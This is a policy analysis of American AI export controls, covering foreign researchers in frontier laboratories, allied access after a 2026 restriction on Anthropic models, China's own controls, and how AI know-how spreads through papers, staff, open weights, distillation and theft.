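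Zheng (2026), in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, reports similar complaints from a July survey by the US-China Business Council, which also had 31 respondents. About a third cited delays in licences for foreign staff. Some said they were struggling to recruit foreigners and staff research projects, and that BIS had rejected applications without good reason.

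Both surveys are small and reached companies through business groups that want faster licensing. Companies with bad experiences may also have been more likely to reply. But the surveys and the official average can both be right. Applications to send sensitive technology to Chinese recipients probably take far longer than those for routine shipments of parts to Canada, and the average excludes applications that are still pending.

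### How much the laboratories depend on foreigners

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a CSET estimate for July 2023 that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. This includes naturalised Americans, green-card holders and Americans who studied overseas, none of whom needs a deemed-export licence.

The best-known figures on Chinese-educated researchers come from MacroPolo, a former think tank that tracked where researchers who published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had studied and worked. The 2024 edition of its study used papers from 2022 and focused on roughly the top fifth of authors. Among those at American institutions, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States, up from 27 and 31 per cent in 2019.

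In the same data, about a third of the top Chinese-educated researchers worked in the United States. American institutions employed 42 per cent of the top group worldwide, and 38 per cent of those employees were Chinese-educated, so they made up about 16 per cent of the whole group. Chinese-educated researchers in all countries made up 47 per cent.

Just Security puts the share much higher, at 72 per cent, and attributes that figure to the same tracker, using papers from 2024. The share is unlikely to have risen from one-third to almost three-quarters in two years, particularly as Chinese companies were hiring heavily, so the higher figure probably covers a narrower group.

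Foreign researchers who settle in the United States tend to stay. In 2025, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese-educated researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019 still did. Those who stayed had built careers under rules that seldom restricted their work, so the finding is weak evidence of what they would do under stricter ones.

AI companies do not publish the nationalities of their staff. In mid-2025, however, Meta named 11 researchers who would join its new "superintelligence" laboratory. All 11 were immigrants, and seven had been born in China. Some may have held green cards or American passports by then, so the list does not show how many would have needed a licence under a new control on AI.

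### Technology control plans

A company with foreign staff and controlled technology usually writes a technology control plan, which sets out who may see which technology and how the company enforces those limits. BIS looks for six elements: commitment from management, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and regular self-evaluation. Chipmakers, aerospace companies and universities have used such plans for decades.

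Just Security recommends that AI laboratories screen people more thoroughly if their access is more dangerous. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search for their names on government lists. Anyone who uses unreleased models, or tests a model's knowledge of weapons or hacking, would also be asked about foreign contacts. The few people who could copy a model's weights or switch off its safeguards would undergo the most thorough investigation.

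AI companies should also log both the questions employees ask a model and the answers it gives. An aerospace company can log who opened a controlled drawing because the drawing already exists, but a model may produce controlled information for the first time in reply to a question. Logging these exchanges would help a company detect misuse and report any mistake to the government.

The company can then confine the most sensitive tasks to a small team. Suppose it wants to know whether a new model can help someone make a nerve agent. A few approved employees could run the tests on a separate system and give their colleagues only the scores. A foreign engineer could use the scores to improve the safeguards without reading the chemistry.

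Under such separation, an engineer who cannot read the model's dangerous answers may find it harder to stop the model from giving them. Logs also don't record conversations. The laser scientists Collins studied learned most from visits and telephone calls, and controlling every such exchange in a laboratory would prevent much of the collaboration that the company hired people for.

### Three researchers and three tasks

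A laboratory might employ a Brazilian with a green card, a British citizen on a work visa and a Chinese citizen on a work visa.

| Task | Green-card holder | British citizen | Chinese citizen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a published paper | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Edit unpublished training code | No licence | Usually no licence | Usually no licence, unless part of the code fits a listed entry |
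| Run a weapons-related evaluation | No licence | Depends on what the model reveals | Depends on what the model reveals, but much more likely to need a licence, which the government may refuse |

The paper is exempt because it is public. Its subject makes no difference.

The training code is unpublished, so the company has to classify it. Ordinary code for training a language model probably falls under EAR99. But if part of the code base performs controlled encryption or helps to design advanced chips, the company may need a licence to show that part to the Chinese researcher. It is less likely to need one for her British colleague, because standing exceptions let companies release some controlled technology to citizens of partner countries. The company could also move the controlled part to a separate folder and give the Chinese researcher the rest.

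In the evaluation, the researchers try to get dangerous information out of the model, and nobody can classify an answer before seeing it. If the answer contains technology on the Commerce Department's list, whether a researcher needs a licence depends on the list entry and the researcher's country. If it contains technical data about a weapon, the State Department's rules apply, and the British researcher may need permission too. The State Department has a policy of denying permission for Chinese citizens, which could also affect the British researcher if he once held Chinese citizenship.

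BIS has not said whether a company "releases" technology to an employee when the company's model generates it in response to the employee's request. Just Security suggests that laboratories may have to keep some employees out of tests designed to produce weapons information, while letting them use the models for other work.

The green-card holder can run the evaluation without a licence, but if he shows a controlled answer to his Chinese colleague, the company has made a deemed export. This is more likely to happen by mistake in a project meeting than on a computer system with access controls.

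### Vetting people by their contacts

Nationality is a poor measure of loyalty, though it is easy to check. Klaus Fuchs became a British subject in 1942, more than a year before he went to the United States to work on the atomic bomb. Under BIS's current rule on citizenship, he would have counted as British. He spied for the Soviet Union because he was a communist, though he had never been a Soviet citizen.

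Just Security proposes judging foreign employees mainly by their contacts and conduct. The State Department's rules already let certain organisations share weapons data with foreign employees after screening them for "substantive contacts" with countries of concern, such as regular travel, business ties or continuing dealings with their agents. For the most sensitive jobs, a laboratory could borrow from the guidelines for government security clearances, which consider factors such as foreign influence and financial problems.

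The proposal would treat individuals more fairly than a ban, but the difference may be smaller than it sounds. A Chinese citizen with parents in Shanghai will probably visit them and call every week. If investigators give such contacts a lot of weight, they will exclude many of the people a nationality rule would exclude. If they ignore family contacts, they may miss one of the ways a government can put pressure on someone abroad. The proposal's clearest advantage is that a company could apply it to American citizens and green-card holders, whom export rules don't cover.

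Employment law makes this kind of vetting difficult. Most leading AI companies are headquartered in California, where an employer that orders an investigative report on someone must disclose the inquiry, get written consent and let the person request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared" with a candidate. But a candidate who never sees the report cannot correct a mistake in it, such as being confused with someone of the same name.

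Federal law also bars employers from discriminating by national origin, except in jobs with security requirements under federal law. Employers may not treat green-card holders worse than citizens unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle allegations that, while trying to follow export rules, it had demanded unnecessary documents from green-card holders. Excluding someone is easier to defend legally when an export rule requires it than when a company does it as a precaution.

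The government could do some of the vetting itself. A presidential memorandum issued about a week before the June order told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with AI companies, and listed help with vetting as one possible form of support. Officials could then give the company only a recommendation, without sharing secret intelligence. Just Security also suggests that Congress override California's disclosure rules for a narrow set of sensitive AI jobs.

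Government investigators also make mistakes. Marine Corps Times reports that academics facing automated vetting by the Pentagon fear a repeat of the China Initiative. Under that programme, which began in 2018, prosecutors charged dozens of scientists of Chinese descent and later dropped many of the cases. David Cattler, a former head of the agency that screens people for security clearances, thinks that automated tools are useful for finding patterns but that human analysts must judge context and intent.

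### The case for excluding some foreign staff

The Information, a technology news site, reported that administration officials had suggested going further by barring foreign employees of American laboratories from frontier models. The idea did not appear in the June 2026 executive order, because the industry objected.

The argument for exclusion is strongest for citizens of China. A report by the Republican majority of the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) points out that Chinese law may require an organisation to hand technology to the state even when American law forbids it. It recommends that export officials presume every Chinese organisation will divert what it receives. The report does not discuss staff in American AI laboratories, but its reasoning could apply to an employee who returns to China or has close relatives there.

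Vetting may not remove this risk, because it examines a person's past, and an honest researcher may come under pressure only after she has passed. A model's weights are a single set of files, so one theft could give a rival the whole product. If a laboratory cannot tell which of a hundred people might be vulnerable, and one mistake would be disastrous, excluding them all may look prudent.

A ban on foreign researchers using frontier models would affect far more people than those who could steal one. Employees who can only send questions to a model cannot copy its weights, but they may need that access to test their own improvements. Excluding them would remove part of the workforce that created the American lead, and some would probably go to foreign competitors. The ban also would not stop a foreign government from recruiting or blackmailing an American.

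A narrower exclusion is easier to defend. Few employees need to handle raw weights or run weapons evaluations, so a laboratory could apply strict rules to those jobs, including nationality limits where the law requires them, and lose relatively little talent. This would not satisfy someone who thinks the main danger lies in training know-how, which many researchers have. Protecting that know-how would require a much broader ban, which would do more damage to the laboratory's work.

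### When a control arrives after the staff

A new control can make a foreign employee's existing work illegal as soon as it takes effect. BIS tried to avoid this in its September 2024 controls by issuing a general licence for quantum technology, which requires no individual application. The licence let foreign staff keep working with most of the technology, though employers of Chinese citizens had to report to BIS.

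For know-how on gate-all-around transistors, the allowance covered foreign staff whom a company already employed when the rule appeared. A person hired later could need a licence to do the same job. The distinction has some logic, though it seems arbitrary, because existing employees already knew much of what the rule was meant to protect. Removing them would have stopped the project, and they would still have had that knowledge.

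The quantum arrangement gives the government less control than individual licences would, because officials do not approve each person in advance. In return, they learn who has the knowledge, and the research continues. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models contained no such allowance at first. A future control on AI could include a general licence from the start.

### What people remember

When a researcher with a deemed-export licence leaves her job, her employer must tell BIS. The employer must also report why she left and whether she has joined another organisation or moved abroad, if it knows. BIS then ends the reporting requirement. She still needs permission to pass on controlled technology, but officials can rarely tell whether she has described a method to a new colleague.

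Even an honest researcher may not know which parts of her knowledge are controlled. Over several years she will have learned some controlled details, a great deal of uncontrolled know-how and a general sense of which ideas are worth trying, and she cannot easily separate them. Her knowledge of failed experiments may be the most useful part, since it can save a new employer months of work. She can pass on that benefit simply by recommending a different approach.

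Dismissing or excluding a researcher does not solve this problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* notes that a scientist who loses a federal grant on security grounds still has the idea, can seek money elsewhere, and may conclude that the idea was good because nobody criticised its merit. An AI researcher who loses access to a model is in a similar position. If she takes a job in Beijing, American export rules will generally not stop her from using what she remembers about training models, because most of it is not on the control list.

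## Can allies share frontier AI and still control it?

A government that shares a controlled technology with an ally has to rely on the ally's export rules and security as well as its own. The ally may resell the technology, or a thief may find it easier to steal there. Because of this retransfer problem, a control is only as effective as the weakest partner's rules and security.

Suppose ten partners each have a 2 per cent chance of leaking a technology in a given year, and the risks are independent. The chance that at least one leaks it is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 per cent. The chance is similar, about 19 per cent, if nine careful partners each have a 0.5 per cent chance and one careless partner has a 15 per cent chance. In that case, improving the careless partner's security would reduce the risk far more than excluding any of the others.

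### From a shared veto to matching rules

COCOM, the Cold War committee, handled the problem by requiring unanimous agreement. Its members, 17 by the end, drew up shared lists of nuclear, military and dual-use items, and any of them could block another's request to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc. But each country enforced the rules itself. COCOM had only 14 staff in the 1980s and could not punish anyone.

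Between 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the Soviet Union with eight computer-controlled machines for milling propellers, in violation of a control that Japan, Norway and every other member had accepted. The United States said the machines made Soviet submarines much harder to detect. Some quieter submarines were at sea before the machines arrived, so it is hard to say how much difference the machines made.

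COCOM closed in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it two years later. Wassenaar's 42 members also agree on their control lists by consensus, but no member can veto another's sale. Russia is a member, and it blocked most new proposals in 2022 and 2023, after invading Ukraine. Spain, Britain, Canada and others then adopted similar national controls on technologies such as quantum computers, and the United States waived some of its licence requirements for countries whose rules matched its own.

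Two countries can adopt the same control list but enforce it very differently, so a partner may also have to change its other laws. Before the United States dropped most licence requirements for defence trade with Australia and Britain in 2024, Australia made it an offence to pass listed technology to most foreigners inside Australia without a permit.

### Laboratories and tests that cross borders

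Frontier AI companies already work across borders. Google DeepMind is based in London but owned by an American company. OpenAI and Anthropic both have researchers in London and Zurich. A team in Paris did much of the work on Meta's first Llama model, and some of its members left to found the French company Mistral.

Governments also test models together. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, by Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI. The institutes found that Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times.

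The British institute has also tested American models before their release. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's first Mythos model for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Testers who find weaknesses that the company then fixes have helped develop the product, even if they never see its weights.

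### Whose rules apply to a joint method?

Suppose a researcher in London and a colleague in California develop a training method together. British law covers listed technology that anyone sends out of Britain, and American law covers technology in the United States and American-origin technology anywhere. If the London researcher invents the first version alone and emails it to California, only the copy there comes under American law. If her colleague improves the method and sends it back, the improvement is still under American law in London.

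British and American rules can both apply to the same file, but they treat foreign staff differently. Britain generally does not count showing technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. It relies more on vetting some foreign researchers in sensitive subjects before granting them visas. Under American rules, showing controlled American technology to a Chinese citizen in a London office can count as exporting it to China.

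This rarely matters now, because neither country lists general know-how for training AI models. If the United States listed it, the London office would have to work out which parts of each method were American. British and American centrifuge engineers found that very difficult in the 1960s, after only a few years of working together.

Under the foreign direct product rule, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover certain items made abroad with American technology, software or equipment, even if the items have never been in the United States. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart an AI processor from the Chinese company Huawei and found a chip that TSMC had made in Taiwan, apparently for the Chinese chip designer Sophgo. Sophgo denied supplying Huawei. TSMC's factories use American equipment, so a chip meant for Huawei needed an American licence.

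If a factory in Arizona had made the same chip and a dealer in Taiwan had shipped it to Huawei, the dealer's shipment would have been a "re-export", which means sending an item covered by the EAR from one foreign country to another. A re-export can need a licence, just as the original export from the United States can.

TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, and the Commerce Department put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. By then, according to CSIS, Huawei had obtained more than two million of the chips. The United States had clear legal authority and a cooperative ally, but it still depended on TSMC to find out who the real customer was.

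### How allies reacted in June 2026

The 12 June order on two Anthropic models made no exception for allies. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that Britain asked for an exception and was told there was "zero chance" of one. NATO also lost access, and the European Union had to negotiate with the White House rather than Anthropic.

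An American official called an exemption for even a G7 ally "completely illogical" in a New York Post report, *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026). Exempting all British citizens would have been hard to apply in practice, but exempting a few named government bodies would have been easier. The Commerce Department did something similar for selected American organisations two weeks later.

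President Emmanuel Macron said France would not buy models that someone could switch off overnight, as DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reports. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for "broad and inclusive" access. In the same article, the German economist Clemens Fuest estimated that Europe has less than 5 per cent of the world's AI infrastructure and the United States has 75 per cent.

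The order probably did not target Europe. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* argues that it reached allies because export control was the only legal tool immediately available, and notes that Americans lost the models too. A member of the House of Lords made a similar defence in a debate on 16 June (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But the motive makes little difference to a hospital or ministry that depends on a model.

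The disagreement continued after the order ended. On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without letting the British institute test it first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with the institute until American agencies had tested them, as Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

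The administration wanted to secure American systems first, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). An official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". But a few weeks earlier, the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so officials had either changed the policy or applied it unevenly.

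The administration dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, credits private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had begun testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks but did not yet have Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

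### Guaranteed access and partial self-reliance

Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, think allies should plan for further withdrawals of access. They argue that the best models are becoming part of a country's cyber defence because attackers will use similar ones. A country that loses access may have to defend itself with weaker tools while its enemies get strong ones by other means.

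Woodward and Rogoyski do not expect most countries to train their own frontier models. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs three to five billion dollars, and they cite estimates that the cost of a frontier training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer uses about 5 megawatts of power, while a frontier cluster uses 25 to 35 times as much.

They recommend that allies negotiate standing guarantees with the United States, including published criteria for any restriction, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies and remedies if access ends. They also recommend that allies store the weights of open models at home, with enough chips to run them. They estimate that this would cost a country with little AI capability tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars. Regular tests would show whether essential services could switch to the open model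 in an emergency.

The open models that allies could fall back on are weaker than the closed models they would replace. The AI Security Institute found that two leading open models, both Chinese, performed about as well on cyber tasks as frontier closed models released four to seven months before them. That may be good enough for sorting alerts or reviewing code, but less so for defending against an attacker with the latest model. Woodward and Rogoyski also suggest using suppliers from both countries that produce frontier models, the United States and China, but many allied governments would not want a Chinese supplier for sensitive work.

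Woodward and Rogoyski's main precedent is satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and could still deny service in a crisis afterwards. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Russia restored its GLONASS system and China built BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that countries will duplicate a technology they depend on if another state can switch it off, because they never fully believe that state's promises.

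This is a good explanation of Galileo, but it weakens the case for relying on guarantees. If allies did not believe American promises about GPS, they may not believe similar promises about AI. A guarantee could still be useful if it included a few months' notice, which would give a hospital or a power company time to switch. GPS was also easier to copy than a frontier AI model in one respect, because the task of telling people where they are hardly changes, while the best AI models are overtaken within months. Europe could take two decades to build a satellite system as good as GPS, but an AI model built that slowly would be obsolete.

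Galileo later showed that helping to create a technology does not guarantee continued access to it, even from neighbouring allies. A British company had built the navigation equipment for many of the satellites, but the EU excluded Britain from sensitive work on the encrypted government service because of Brexit. Britain studied building its own system but gave up in 2020.

A British minister told the Lords that sovereignty meant having leverage over technologies that others cannot do without. ASML has given the Netherlands such leverage in chipmaking. Britain's testing expertise may provide some too, but the United States has its own testers and managed without the British institute in September. Britain has also said it will work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026).

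### Why more sharing can mean more leaks

The argument against unrestricted sharing is that every new copy of a model's weights is another target for thieves. Klaus Fuchs and Abdul Qadeer Khan both stole secrets from joint projects between allies, and the partners could not undo the damage.

Security in the United States may also be weak. According to Butcher, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the British institute, told the Guardian that AI companies' security could not prevent a hostile country from stealing their models. If he is right, keeping the weights in America does not make them safe. But poorly protected copies in other countries would still make theft easier.

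Sharing safety research can also reveal secrets. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) warns that tests of a model's knowledge of weapons may involve sensitive national security information, and that some safety methods also make models more capable. The paper is about rivals, so the risks should be smaller between allies.

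Some safety knowledge is easy to share without revealing the dangerous technology itself. As Bucknall and colleagues describe, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs in the early 1960s for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Both countries benefited, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets. Similarly, an AI company might share a method for detecting misuse without sharing the model's weights.

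Most of the access allies lost in June did not involve copies of the weights. A British ministry with a Mythos account could misuse the model or let someone steal its password, but it had no copy of the weights to leak. The risk of leaked weights is therefore a strong argument against sending them to many partners, but a much weaker one against letting allied governments use a hosted model.

### China's controls on its own AI

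China also restricts the export of AI technology, through a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In August 2020 the government added speech-recognition technology and systems that use people's data to recommend content, while the Trump administration was trying to force the sale of TikTok's American business. The change gave Beijing a say over the app's recommendation algorithm. TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, completed a deal in January 2026 that gave control of the American business to a new joint venture, which licenses the algorithm and retrains it on American data.

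China's government can also act after a company has left. Manus, which makes an AI agent, began in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta agreed to buy it for more than $2 billion. The commerce ministry said in January 2026 that it would examine whether the deal complied with China's rules on exporting technology and investing abroad. The Financial Times reported in March that the authorities had barred two of the founders from leaving China. In April the government prohibited the purchase and told the companies to undo it.

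The Manus decision resembles American re-export rules in that China claimed authority over a business that had moved abroad. China made the decision after the sale, so an order to undo the deal can return the company to its former owners, but Meta's engineers will still know what they learned in the meantime.

China also sometimes tries to keep its AI researchers at home. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. DeepSeek reportedly held some employees' passports. Such limits can stop researchers from passing on know-how in person, but they also keep Chinese researchers from learning what others are doing.

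Chinese companies still publish the weights of many strong models. Beijing could stop that with a few additions to rules it issued in 2023, according to Compliance Week. Foreign users would keep any weights they had already downloaded but might not get the next version. An ally that chose Chinese open models as protection against American restrictions would then depend on Beijing's decisions.

### Three ways to share

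Governments can let trusted countries share technology without licences, approve each recipient, or give allies access to a model while keeping its weights and training methods at home.

| Arrangement | What it protects | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Licence-free sharing among trusted states | Joint research, and the group's lead over outsiders if every member enforces the rules | One weak member can leak the technology; countries need time to match their laws |
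| Case-by-case approval | The most sensitive items, because officials can refuse a risky recipient | Delay and uncertainty; decisions may depend on lobbying |
| Access without weights or methods | The weights themselves, and the ability to withdraw access | The ally cannot improve the model or rely on having it; users may copy some abilities from its answers |

Licence-free sharing suits partners who contribute to the technology. It would let laboratories in London and California exchange controlled methods every day without waiting for permission. But the group sharing this way has to stay small enough for members to check one another's security, which would exclude some useful partners.

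Case-by-case approval had become common for the most powerful American models by July 2026. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, reports that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. This can work for a few dozen customers, but it gave the British institute two policies in about three weeks, which makes it hard to plan a testing programme.

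Hosted access protects the producer because the producer can end it, but this also makes the ally worry about losing access. A written promise to give notice before ending access would ease that worry with little risk to the model weights. The United States would probably want an exception for emergencies, however, and officials regarded the situation in June as one.

Hosted access could be enough for testers at the British institute and for most network defenders, but researchers at Google DeepMind in London need the methods and often the weights because they are helping to build the next model. If the United States ever controls that know-how, Google will need matching rules in the two countries or a licence for the London team. Otherwise it will have to move the work to one side of the Atlantic.

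## How does AI knowledge spread despite export controls?

Much of frontier AI has already spread. The general ideas are public, and rivals usually match a leading model's abilities within months. The practical know-how for training such a model has spread least, though some of it leaks. Whether frontier AI is "not yet diffused" depends on whether a government wants to protect the ideas, the abilities or the know-how.

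### Ideas, know-how and finished models

The main ideas behind language models are public. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design that nearly all language models use. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a leaked Google memo from 2023, which argued that the leading laboratories had "no moat", or nothing to stop others from overtaking them. But according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, American developers have made every frontier model since 2023.

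Ideas are of little use without computing power, and the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power that frontier systems need. A rival also needs know-how. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced that its new model, GLM-5.3, used the same base model as GLM-5.2. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the company attributed every improvement to post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model already trained on a huge body of text. A competitor can learn from this where to look for gains, but it still has to work out which tasks to train on, how to grade the answers and when to stop.

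A finished model can spread without any of this knowledge. People can pay to use it, download a copy if the developer allows it, or train another model to imitate it.

### Papers and people

Publication spreads ideas quickly and know-how more slowly, because papers usually leave out practical details and failed experiments. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) exempt published information, so the law does almost nothing to stop this spread. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that published training techniques and open models will help other countries catch up with the United States. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which opposes a race for AI dominance and wants governments to be able to halt frontier development.

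AI knowledge spreads through people, who have know-how that papers leave out. Yao Shunyu, who had worked on AI agents at OpenAI, became chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent in December 2025. Export law seldom stops anyone from using such experience, because most know-how for training models is not on the control list. Barnett and Scher suggest studying lighter measures, such as requiring employees on the most advanced projects to report foreign travel. Reporting might reveal a suspicious pattern, but it would not stop employees from sharing know-how in conversation.

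### Open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives others the model's abilities but not its training data or full training method. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that users can remove safeguards from an open model and that nobody can withdraw it.

American companies mostly keep the weights of their best models private. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, two days before it launched the closed model GPT-5. Epoch AI gives the open model 141 points and GPT-5 150 on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

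The strongest open models now come from China, and American officials have little power over what Chinese companies put online. The EAR normally exempt published weights anyway. The White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models reportedly do not cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### Distillation

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, is a standard way for laboratories to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is over companies that distill a competitor's model without permission. Fortune (2026) describes a long-running debate about the line between fraud and normal industry practice.

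In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In April the White House promised to act against such campaigns, but they continued on a larger scale. Lawfare reports that Anthropic told lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. ThePrint reports that by September Anthropic had attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. The two counts overlap, so they cannot be added. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 each.

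If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the 151 million exchanges would total about 300 billion tokens, or 2 per cent of what Meta used to train its largest Llama 3.1 model. That is far too little to replace a model's basic training, but it is a very large supply of examples for post-training. Distillation can therefore save a rival much of the work of finding good answers, but the rival still needs a capable base model and a lot of computing power.

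In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) name six Chinese companies and call distillation the core of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement". They say that distillation greatly shortens development and lowers its cost, and that the Chinese government probably knows about the practice. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation, but the agencies' support makes it more credible. Still, a large number of exchanges does not show how much they improved a rival model.

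Export rules are poorly suited to preventing distillation. Under the Commerce Department's published advice, using a program online is not normally an export, and most of a model's answers contain no listed technology. Companies rely on their terms of service and on finding and closing suspicious accounts. Restricting a model to trusted customers helps, but may not be enough. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions a distillation case involving its most capable class of models, Fable and Mythos.

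### Theft and independent discovery

Thieves can copy a model's weights, which gives them the whole product, or internal documents, which may contain unpublished know-how. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied more than a thousand confidential files about Google's AI data centres while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. Both offences were crimes whether or not the files were on an export control list. Export controls can add to a thief's punishment, but only good security prevents the theft. Barnett and Scher judged in 2025 that laboratories protected their training methods poorly, and possibly their weights too.

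Export controls do not cover independent discovery, because nothing crosses the border. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely used "reasoning" model, in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. Four months later, DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published its method. OpenAI had helped its rivals simply by showing that such a model was possible.

R1 may not be purely the result of DeepSeek's own discoveries. The American agencies say that DeepSeek ran organised campaigns to extract reasoning abilities from American models for R1. DeepSeek denies training R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can develop a method itself and still use a competitor's answers at some stage. The published method is useful to other developers either way.

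### How far behind are the rivals?

Estimates of America's AI lead over China mostly fall between four and nine months. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, compared DeepSeek's V4 Pro with American models across several fields, while AISI examined only cyber skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists newer cyber results. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that China's lag could reach nine months.

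| Source and date | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | Best Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, general ability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open and closed models, general ability | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Leading open and closed models, cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
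| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |
| Ahmed, November 2026 | Chinese models and their competitors | Up to 9 months |

A lag in months measures how long ago the leading model was no better than the follower is now. For example, Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index when it was released on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind on its first day. If no better open model had appeared by 28 May, the lag would have grown to more than six months without any change in either model.

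Epoch AI repeated this comparison for every day from January to May and took the average. Because test scores are uncertain, it also recalculated them many times from random samples of the results. It counted an open model as having caught up if the model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples. This generous rule produced the four-month estimate. When Epoch AI required the open model to score higher outright, the lag rose to six months.

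The gap averaged eight points. Epoch AI also finds that the frontier has advanced about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, advancing eight points takes almost seven months, which is closer to the stricter estimate.

*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned China Daily, put the difference between the two countries' best models at about 3 per cent, the smallest on record. A percentage gap can represent a short or long lag, depending on how quickly models improve. On a test where leading models gain one percentage point a month, a three-point gap is a lag of three months. If they gain only a third of a point a month, it is a lag of nine months.

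The true lead may be longer than most of these estimates. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers focus on the latter. Leading American companies also keep some of their strongest models unreleased. Barnett and Scher add that a developer could deliberately make a model underperform in a rival's evaluation. Even without such manipulation, results vary by subject. CAISI placed V4 Pro about eight months behind in general ability, but on AISI's short cyber tasks it matched a model released five months earlier.

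### What Kimi K3 could do

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's next model, shortly before the company published its weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two tests.

ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It uses 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the best earlier open model. However, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The best closed models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

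The other test was a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. It had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The evaluators gave each model a way into the network and a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models got to between steps 28 and 29.

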